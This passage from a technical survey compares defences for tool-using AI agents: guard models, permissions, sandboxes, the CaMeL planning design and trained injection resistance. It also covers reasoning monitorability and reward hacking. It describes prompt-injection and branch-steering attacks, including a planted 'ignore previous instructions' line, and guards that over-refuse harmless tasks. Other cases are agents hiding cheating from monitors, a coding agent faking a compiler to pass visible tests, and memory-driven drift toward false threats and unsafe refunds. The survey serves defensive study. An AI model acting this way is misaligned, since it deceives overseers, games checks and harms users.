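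| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolSafe | 4.7 | 10.2 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tri-Guard | 6.1 | 81.3 | 39.2 |

With Kimi, ToolSafe stopped nearly all the attacks but cut task completion from 57.7% to 10.1%. Tri-Guard let through a few more attacks but raised completion to 75.1%. Tri-Guard's training data may explain the difference, because it includes many runs in which a legitimate task contained a planted instruction and the correct decision was "update". Without this training, the same base model stopped slightly more attacks when used as the guard, but agents completed far fewer tasks.

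Tri-Guard still refuses too often when there is no attack. Agents without a guard refused 0% to 4% of harmless AgentHarm tasks, compared with 12.5% to 19.3% with Tri-Guard and 10.2% to 24.4% with ToolSafe. Tri-Guard also increased the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds with Qwen3-32B as the agent, and the slowest step took 27.5 seconds.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, reported more favorable results for TS-Guard. They used a newer agent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and compared TS-Guard with StepGuard, their own 4-billion-parameter guard. AgentDyn also tests agents with planted instructions. For AgentHarm, the attack column shows a score for how much of a harmful request the agent carries out.

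| Test | Attacks: no guard | Attacks: TS-Guard | Attacks: StepGuard | Tasks: no guard | Tasks: TS-Guard | Tasks: StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| AgentDyn | 21.2 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 70.9 | 58.4 | 52.8 |

TS-Guard's main weakness here was that it missed unsafe calls. In a separate analysis, it judged 94.4% of safe examples correctly but only 74.7% of unsafe ones.

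The two teams used different agents, attacks and scoring rules, and neither isolated the cause of the disagreement. The planted text in the Tri-Guard tests told the agent to ignore its previous instructions and use no tool except the attacker's. It stayed in the context, so a guard could easily have treated each later step as part of the attack. Each team also found its own guard to be the best overall. These results may not carry over to another agent, so a developer should count both missed attacks and blocked tasks before relying on a guard.

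StepGuard's training addresses both kinds of error. Zheng and colleagues generated sets of trajectories that are identical up to a risky step, where the agent takes the unsafe action, refuses, or finds a safe way to continue. They added harmless tasks that use the same tools, so that the guard would not learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. During reinforcement learning, they gave more weight to whichever examples, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately. On AgentDojo, this weighting raised the share of completed tasks from 85.3% to 90.7%, while attack success rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per check and accounted for about 7% of the total time per task.

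### Checks for ordinary mistakes

Most bad tool calls in an office would probably be mistakes rather than attacks. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. Before each call, a guard checks whether the details are valid, whether the agent has skipped a necessary tool, and whether the call is relevant. The agent can revise a faulty call twice. If the call is still faulty, the harness blocks it and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

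Without the guard, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the tasks. With the guard, it succeeded on 30 of these, and the guard wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 tasks that had succeeded before. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt instead raised the model's score by 0.4 points, compared with 5.7 points for the guard.

The false-alarm rate of 0.5% is much lower than those of the security guards, but the rates aren't directly comparable because these checks mainly detect faulty tool use rather than malicious instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the tasks, ran the guard's checks and judged the results, so the same weaknesses could affect all three steps. Human reviewers agreed with its judgements in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Seven of the eight authors work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform.

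### Limits that need no judgement

Ordinary code can restrict an agent without deciding whether a particular call is wise. The simplest restriction is a short tool list. If the office assistant has no tool for deleting invoices, neither a mistake nor an injected comment can make it delete one. Fewer tools may also make the agent more accurate. In the tests by Naik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.2% on tasks with one available tool to 62.3% on tasks with seven, though part of the drop may be because the tasks with more tools were harder in other ways.

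Permissions limit what each remaining tool can do. The firm could give the assistant a database account that can read invoices but not change them. The email tool could take the address from the customer's record instead of letting the model enter one. It could also fill in a fixed reminder template, so that the model chooses only the invoice. Then the comment on Marlow's invoice couldn't cause the customer list to be added to the email, even if the guard missed the comment. But the assistant could no longer answer a customer's unusual question.

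A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. It suits coding agents, whose commands are too varied for a developer to list in advance. An agent in a sandbox can still damage the files inside it, but it can't read files outside it, such as payroll records, or send code to an unknown server. The sandbox gives little protection if the agent misuses a connection that the task needs, such as one to a mail server.

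Limits on steps and spending reduce the damage from a failure. A cap of ten tool calls would stop an agent that keeps repeating the same search, and a cap of one email per request would prevent a burst of reminders. Neither cap would stop a single email to the wrong customer. A tight limit can also interrupt legitimate work, which may leave records inconsistent.

The harness can ask a person for approval before it takes an action that can't be undone. The request should show the details that person needs to check. An employee who sees only "Send email?" can't tell whether the recipient is right, so the screen should also show Marlow's name, the message, the due date and today's date.

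These controls fit the invoice trajectory as follows:

| Step | Limits that need no model | What a guard could add | What both could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for unpaid invoices | Read-only account, with the employee's own permissions | Notice a search unrelated to reminders | A wrong due date in the database |
| Look up account 117 | One customer record per request | Notice that the agent wants a different customer | An out-of-date email address |
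| Email the reminder | Address taken from the record, fixed template, one email, employee's approval | Notice text that came from an invoice comment | A payment that arrived this morning |
| Report to the employee | Compare the report with the mail server's log | Notice a claim with no support in the history | A message that the mail server accepted but Marlow never received |

The employee's approval is the only control in the table that might use information from outside the system. For example, the employee may remember that Marlow called that morning to say it had paid.

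### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many permission requests may start to approve them without reading, which developers call approval fatigue. In a 2026 post about its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. This does not prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But it is hard for users to keep paying close attention when they rarely find a reason to say no.

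Developers of coding agents mostly respond by having the agent ask users for permission less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use, because the agent could work freely inside fixed boundaries. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also combines a sandbox with a separate setting for when the agent must ask. Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks actions for the user. This reduces interruptions, but the classifier has the same weakness as every model-based guard, and Anthropic acknowledges that it misses some dangerous actions.

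The office assistant needs the employee's approval only once, before it sends the email. Searches change nothing, so the harness can run them without approval, within the employee's permissions. If the firm sent hundreds of reminders a day, approving each one would become tedious. The harness could then send routine reminders automatically and require approval only for unusual ones, such as those involving a large debt or a customer who had recently changed address.

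### Editing a thought

A person can also step in before the model chooses an action. In one ALFWorld game, Yao and colleagues let a ReAct agent fail, then removed a false statement from one of its thoughts and added hints to another. The agent changed its behaviour and completed the task.

The same method could help the office assistant. When its search for "overdue" returns nothing, it might write that no customer is late paying. The employee could replace that thought with a note to search for unpaid invoices by due date. This takes less effort than dictating every tool call, because one corrected thought can guide several later actions. But someone has to read the thoughts while the agent works, and a busy employee may not have time.

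The model may still ignore an edited thought. If the firm needs to guarantee that an email does not go out, the harness has to block the email tool.

### What written reasoning reveals

Yao and colleagues also suggested that people could read an agent's thoughts to understand the basis for its actions. The experiments that replaced a model's reasoning give this some support, because the model's action often changed. But a thought that influences an action can still leave out other influences on it.

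Anthropic researchers tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the response, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Someone reading the other explanations would have seen a plausible argument for the answer and no sign that the hint had influenced it.

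In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a monitoring model caught more cheating on coding tasks when it could read an agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions. They also found that penalising suspicious reasoning during training could teach the agent to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

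The usefulness of this evidence may also vary between models. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing, for instance from its written reasoning. A check that worked on an older model's reasoning may therefore miss more after a developer upgrades the model, even if the rest of the harness stays the same.

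A thought that mentions a harmful plan is a good reason to stop and investigate, but one that seems harmless is much weaker evidence that the action is safe. For example, if the assistant writes that it is sending a routine reminder, the harness should still compare the recipient with the invoice.

Developers disagree about whether a guard should receive the agent's reasoning. TS-Guard receives it, which may help it recognise that the agent is following a planted instruction. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. Mou and colleagues did not test TS-Guard without the agent's reasoning, so their results don't show how much that reasoning helps or misleads it. The guard's own analysis is also written reasoning, and may not reflect what determined the verdict.

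### When acceptable steps add up to harm

An action can be acceptable alone and harmful as part of a series. One reminder to Marlow is normal, but five in an afternoon would be a nuisance, even if each had the right name and amount. Similarly, the firm might let the assistant look up only one customer at a time so that it can't copy the whole customer file. An agent that looked up every customer separately would end up with the same information.

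TS-Guard checks one proposed call at a time, but its input includes the earlier actions and observations, so it can detect some of these patterns. It could flag the fifth reminder, for example. The first few customer lookups would be harder to flag, because they might be legitimate and the guard's input doesn't include the calls that follow.

Judging a single call and judging a finished trajectory are different skills. Zheng and colleagues tested the same guards on both, using three sets of complete trajectories and two sets of single steps. These are their average accuracies, in percent:

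| Guard | Complete trajectories | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 74.1 | 52.5 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 76.4 | 60.8 |
| TS-Guard | 71.5 | 84.0 |
| StepGuard | 83.0 | 84.8 |

The two columns use different examples, so the difference between the scores in a row doesn't measure the gap exactly. But the ranking also changes between columns, with ShieldAgent better than TS-Guard on complete trajectories and much worse on single steps. StepGuard was trained on equal numbers of both kinds of example, which probably helps explain its more even scores.

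Even good judgements about single steps may do little for the final result. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested this with agents that operate a desktop computer. They took ordinary tasks that the agent could already complete and added something it had to leave alone. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser that also contains visits to other sites. Deleting the whole browsing history completes the task but destroys records the user wanted to keep.

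The best guard in their test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified 79.9% of 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then used it to supervise an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 45 complete tasks. Without the guard, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent still finished 28 safely, and unsafe completions fell only to 15. The guard corrected one unsafe run and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it.

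The 79.9% figure came partly from easier examples, such as normal progress on unmodified tasks, where the guard made no errors. On actions from the modified tasks, the four guards in the study got only 43% to 57% right. Unlike TS-Guard, these guards received only the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, not the earlier steps. The earlier steps might have helped in some cases, but they would not show which records the user wanted to keep.

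A harness can use ordinary code to check for harmful sequences of actions. It can count the reminders sent to each customer, add up the records an agent has read, or block outside emails after the agent has opened a confidential file. These rules are reliable for patterns a developer has foreseen. A model that reviews the whole sequence may detect other patterns. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of monitoring agents' sequences of actions as well as individual actions.

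Reviewing a sequence takes more computation as the history grows, and the evidence may become clear only after some harm has occurred. By the time a monitor detects five reminders, Marlow has already received them. The harness can reduce this harm by running the sequence check before each irreversible action, which here means reviewing the earlier reminders before the assistant sends another.

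## CaMeL: fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", protects an agent from prompt injection. A model writes the whole plan before any model reads untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in a web page or invoice can't add a step to the plan. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

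In later tests, CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but agents using it completed fewer legitimate tasks. ReAct was designed to adapt to surprises, which a plan written in advance can't do. Developers have also trained models to resist injected instructions inside an ordinary ReAct loop, and they report low failure rates.

### Why a ReAct loop is hard to protect

A ReAct agent samples each action from $π(a_t | c_t)$, where the context $c_t$ contains the observations so far. Anyone who can write part of an observation can therefore influence every later action until the harness removes that text from the context.

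When the small firm's office assistant searches for the overdue invoice, the result contains Marlow Joinery's account number and a comment that someone at Marlow typed. The assistant still has to look up the customer and send the email, and the comment is in its context when it chooses each tool call. If the comment contains a request for the firm's customer list, the model might look up every customer and email the results to Marlow.

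The harness can't solve this by hiding all observations, because the agent needs the account number for its next step. Observations can also change the agent's behaviour in useful ways, as when a search returns nothing and the agent tries different terms. A malicious comment also reaches the agent as an observation. To tell the two apart, the agent's model or a separate guard has to interpret the text, and either can be wrong.

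CaMeL avoids much of this judgement. Its plan $P$ comes from $π(P | u, T)$, where $u$ is the user's request and $T$ describes the tools. Observations are not inputs, so they can't change what the plan contains.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, and has three components:

- The planner is a model that receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
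- The reader is a model without tools. It receives untrusted text and a question about it, and returns a value such as a date or a name.
- The interpreter is ordinary code that runs the program. It makes the tool calls, stores the results and labels each value with where it came from and who may see it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the details of the call and their labels (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

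Suppose that the firm's customers put their order numbers in the comments field, and that a reminder should quote them. For the overdue invoice, the planner might write this program:

```
1  invoice  = search_invoices(unpaid=True, due_before=today())[0]
2  customer = get_customer(invoice.account)
3  order_no = ask_reader("Find the order number", invoice.comments)
4  send_email(to=customer.email,
5             body=f"Order {order_no}: £{invoice.amount} is overdue.")
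```

Marlow's email address goes through the program as follows:

1. When the planner writes line 4, it has no address. It uses the name `customer.email` for a value that the interpreter will find later.
2. At line 2, the interpreter fetches Marlow's record and labels the address as coming from the customer file.
3. At line 4, the interpreter checks the firm's rule for email. Suppose the rule requires an address from the customer file and a recipient who may see everything in the message. Marlow passes, because the amount and the order number both concern its own invoice.
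4. The interpreter puts the address into the tool call and sends the email. The planner never reads the address.

If Marlow's comment contains a request for the customer list, the planner never reads that either. The reader does, and the comment may mislead it, but the worst the reader can do is return a bad order number. No line in the program fetches the customer list, so the email can't include it.

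The comment would be more dangerous if the employee had said that the billing address was on the invoice. The planner might then have the reader take the address from the comments, and a false address there could send the reminder to a stranger. The address's label would show that it came from the comments, so the rule would deny the call, whether or not the address was genuine.

### What the design guarantees

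*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls that its program allows, and the program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. This holds however persuasive the injected text is, whereas a guard has to recognise an attack to stop it. CaMeL's rules add protection for the data in each call.

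The guarantee still leaves an attacker some influence. Suppose the program skips the reminder whenever the reader reports that the customer disputes the bill. Marlow could then avoid reminders by falsely disputing the bill in a comment. In this attack, called branch steering, the comment selects one of the paths the planner wrote but can't create a new one. Untrusted text can also distort a summary the reader writes. If the employee pastes a malicious instruction into the request, the planner will treat it as trusted.

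Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that the interpreter's labels can also miss some of the ways a secret affects a value. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the marker never runs, so the interpreter doesn't label the marker as depending on the balance. A later email sent only to "rich" customers would then reveal that the balance is high.

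They also found that the interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into a longer text, as the order number is in line 5. A third leak arises because CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof covering such cases, and they built their own system that has one.

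### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested CaMeL mainly on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill described in a text file.

The benchmark pairs each task with several attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, for a total of 629 test cases. It measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Ordinary code checks the results, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model used to judge them.

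*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested CaMeL on the whole AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The team had to adapt CaMeL's released code, which may have lowered its score. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, describe its performance penalty on AgentDojo as "comparatively modest".

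The rules may explain much of the difference. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with and without them, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without rules | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL with rules | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Randori | 75.0 | 64.6 |

Each figure comes from three runs of 16 tasks, so the differences between Randori and CaMeL without rules could easily be due to chance. The loss from turning on CaMeL's rules is larger and appeared with both models.

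The rules stopped few additional attacks on this benchmark. Across the two models, attackers succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the rules and in none of 588 with them. Garby and colleagues explain that about two thirds of the banking attacks need a tool call the plan for the user's task would never contain, so planning in advance is generally enough to defeat them. The rules matter more when the plan already includes the tool the attacker wants, such as one for making payments, and the attacker only has to change the details.

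CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, found that on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, without its data rules, on groups of agents doing industrial tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

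### What a fixed plan can't do

Most of the task failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the program lacked a necessary step that became apparent only after a tool had returned its result. A ReAct agent could have made another tool call at that point.

For the HotpotQA question about the Colorado orogeny, a program could search for the orogeny, have the reader extract the name "High Plains" and search for it, without the planner ever seeing the name. But the second search returned a page listing two regions that the name could mean, and the program would need a branch written in advance to handle this.

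The planner also has to write code for results it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output format, which most agents can work out by looking at a result. Some programs still carried on with the wrong data. For instance, when a tool couldn't find records for the requested dates, it might return records for nearby dates, and the program had no step to check for this.

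Some tasks are harder still because the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. If an employee says "pay this bill as the file describes", the file has to determine the payment. An attacker who replaces the file can redirect the money without adding any step to the plan. Two of the 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, and both were of this kind. According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper excludes such attacks from the threats it covers.

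In another banking task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Without CaMeL's rules, the planner sometimes wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. Although the program was fixed, it gave the file's author almost as much control as a ReAct loop would.

AgentDojo may understate how often these problems arise. According to the *StepGuard* paper, AgentDyn, a newer benchmark from a different team, puts more emphasis on longer tasks, changing plans and helpful instructions from third parties. A design that ignores all instructions in what it reads would presumably do worse on AgentDyn.

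### Options between a fixed plan and a free loop

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set out six ways to restrict an agent. Their common principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The firm could apply the patterns like this:

| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What a malicious comment could still do |
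|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a prepared action, such as "remind overdue customers", and never reads the results | Nothing to the model's choices |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls, then carries them out with the results in its context | Change the wording or details of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each invoice and answers yes or no to one question, and code combines the answers | Cause a wrong answer about its own invoice |
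| Dual LLM | A planner handles values by name, and a reader without tools processes the text | Corrupt the value that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt a value or select a branch |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the employee's request once the model has turned it into a database query | Affect the answer, because the pattern removes only the request |

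The action selector is the safest and the least flexible. It would suit routine reminders, but the assistant couldn't deal with a customer who replied that the goods had never arrived. Map-reduce suits large collections, because a malicious document can't affect how the model reads the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

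Another system, FIDES, is slightly closer to ReAct. It calls the planner again after every action but hides the contents of the results (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). ACE, described in *SPA* (2026), plans with general kinds of tool and matches them to the installed ones later. It cannot proceed if no installed tool fits, or if the request lacks the detail to define the tool it needs.

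### Adding flexibility to a fixed plan

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such agents normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In the adapted version, the planner writes branches in advance for expected situations, such as a browser that is already open or a cookie notice. A second model then identifies from the screen which situation applies.

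These plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 in CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. About half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models and improved the performance of some smaller ones. The scoring can count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so a user who gets one attempt should expect a lower success rate.

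More branches also give an attacker more paths to choose from. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent could click on the advertisement and land on the attacker's site. The researchers tested checks that compare the screen with the page's code or consult a second model, but these checks can also fail.

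Randori recovers flexibility differently, by letting its planner state in advance that the program may use a particular untrusted value, such as an amount from a bill, in a sensitive action. Using Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with this permission and 62.5% without it. The permission also allowed the two successful attacks with replaced payment instructions, both of which occurred with GPT-5.2. Randori first runs its programs on artificial data, so that it can correct them safely before running them on the real accounts.

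CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinating agent that requested job applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. All three used CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database reached the messaging agent as part of its request, and the agent's planner treated the request as trusted. The planner then added an email sending the applicants' details to the attacker.

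Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately and hide the data from the receiving planner. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with the separate channels. They ran these tests without CaMeL's data rules.

### The case for trained resistance

A developer can avoid the drawbacks of a fixed plan by using a model that has learned to ignore injected instructions. The agent keeps its ReAct loop and can still change its plan after reading a result. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 without CaMeL, but 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They warn that stronger attacks might still work.

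OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an attacking model that learns alongside them. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the prompt itself. It resisted more than 97% of attacks on several tests of indirect injection, where the instruction is in something the agent reads. OpenAI found no loss of ability or increase in needless refusals. The 0.05% figure is weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar attackers, because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks in training.

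Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that, according to OpenAI's figures, the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resistance to direct injection and 97.13% for resistance to indirect injection. The indirect injection score is the relevant one for an assistant that reads customers' comments.

Anthropic's reported results combine training with other safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. This result depended on two checks, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the success rate was 3.7%. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time when given 15 attempts.

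A public competition provides more independent evidence, although AI developers helped to design and sponsor it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker usually would.

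Even a 0.5% success rate means one success in every 200 attempts, and an attacker can easily send many emails. Success rates stayed roughly constant during the competition, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked. More training examples may not solve this. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

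Training can also make a model refuse harmless work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect the model associated the well-known benchmark with attacks, so it may refuse less often in ordinary use.

The firm can use a resistant model inside CaMeL, where it would make the reader harder to fool. The firm knows the steps for routine reminders in advance, so it would lose little flexibility by using a fixed program for them. When a customer writes to dispute "the charge we discussed in spring", the assistant's next step depends on what it reads and finds. A ReAct loop with a resistant model would handle such a dispute better, provided the assistant can only draft a reply and an employee decides whether to send it.

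## Feedback that rewards the wrong thing: controls on evaluators and memory

An agent that learns from feedback gets better at whatever its evaluator measures. If the evaluator covers only part of what the user wants, the agent can raise its score while doing the rest of the job worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. The problem is well known from training, where scores change a model's parameters. It can also occur when the parameters are fixed, because the model changes its behaviour in response to feedback in its context.

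The small firm could easily cause this by running its office assistant in a Reflexion loop, in which the assistant writes itself a lesson after each failure and tries again. The evaluator counts a reminder as a success if the customer pays within a week. Marlow Joinery ignores a polite first reminder, and the assistant notes that its wording was too soft. The second reminder mentions late fees and also fails. The third threatens court action the firm does not intend to take, and Marlow pays. The evaluator records a success, although the firm has made a false threat and may have lost a customer.

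### Rewriting to please a judge

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) reported an early case in which a model rewrote tweets over several rounds to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), by a separate team of Pan, He and colleagues, notes that this experiment used simulated people instead of real ones.

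An agent can drift in this way through its wording or its choice of actions. The threat to Marlow is a change of wording. If the assistant began emailing Marlow every morning or writing to Marlow's clients about the debt, that would be a change of actions, and a check on the wording of each email would miss it.

In the tweet experiment, the score did not measure the harm. Pan and colleagues tested whether repeated revision can also distort a score for the quality it is meant to measure. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting changes. Another copy acted as the author and rewrote it. After five rounds, three people scored each version using the same rubric, and nobody scored two versions from the same run.

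With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay in isolation gave scores close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade these essays reasonably well, but not after taking part in the editing.

The shared history seems to have caused the problem. The gap appeared when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same context misread the rubric in the same way. The judge and the human graders agreed most on grammar and punctuation, which leave less room for interpretation.

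GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its essays were rising by the end. The study is small and both models are old, so it can't show how large the effect is today. It also did not test the obvious remedy of using different models to write and judge the essays.

### Coding agents and visible tests

A software test looks more reliable than a model's opinion, because a program either passes or fails. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, examined how much a pass is worth. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run one set of tests, each of which checked a single feature. A hidden set checked combinations of the same features, which the written specification also required. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

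$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored far lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was about 43 to 48 points. The worst gaps were larger on bigger programs, reaching 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines.

In one run, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler. It first produced a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a version that contained no compiler. This version recognised each visible test program and returned a stored answer, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the fake compiler over the real one because it scored higher on the visible tests.

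Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. For example, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *SpecBench* counts this as reward hacking too, but that is a broad use of the term, because an honest programmer without enough skill or time could write the same program. The gap between the visible and hidden scores is better read as a measure of how much the visible score overstates the quality of the work.

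*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests more directly whether agents take a shortcut when they find one. It plants exploitable flaws in machine-learning tasks, and its judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Because the tasks were artificial and always contained a shortcut, this rate does not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, which is more worrying for a developer who hopes to solve the problem with an instruction.

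Reinforcement learning may increase reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model with more reinforcement learning, and found much more reward hacking in R1-Zero. *SpecBench* gives the rates as 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero.

However, selecting agents by score does not always make them worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote their own harnesses, and the researchers selected the versions that earned higher grades. Later versions cheated less often on a separate set of programming tasks, although the grade did not measure cheating. The researchers could not identify which changes were responsible, so a developer can't count on the same result.

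### What memory adds

A stored lesson can lead an agent to repeat a bad habit in later tasks. If the assistant stores the lesson that polite reminders don't work, it may threaten every late customer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats revising lasting prompts as one of three routes to reward hacking, along with changing a model's parameters and selecting among its outputs.

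In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past conversations and ratings. Its behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds, then suddenly became much less safe by round 60. According to the logs, it had just received a high rating after refunding a customer who made an unreasonable request. The agent then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions, but it shows that an agent may learn a bad rule from very little evidence.

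They also wrote memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In each, an action had earned good ratings in the past but was wrong for the new request. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly followed the ratings. In one case, past patients had liked reassurance, and Gemini told someone with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. None of the models made these mistakes without the memories.

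Lessons from harmless work can also make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent collect strategies while it fixed ordinary software bugs. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% beforehand to 54.4% with the strategies in its context.

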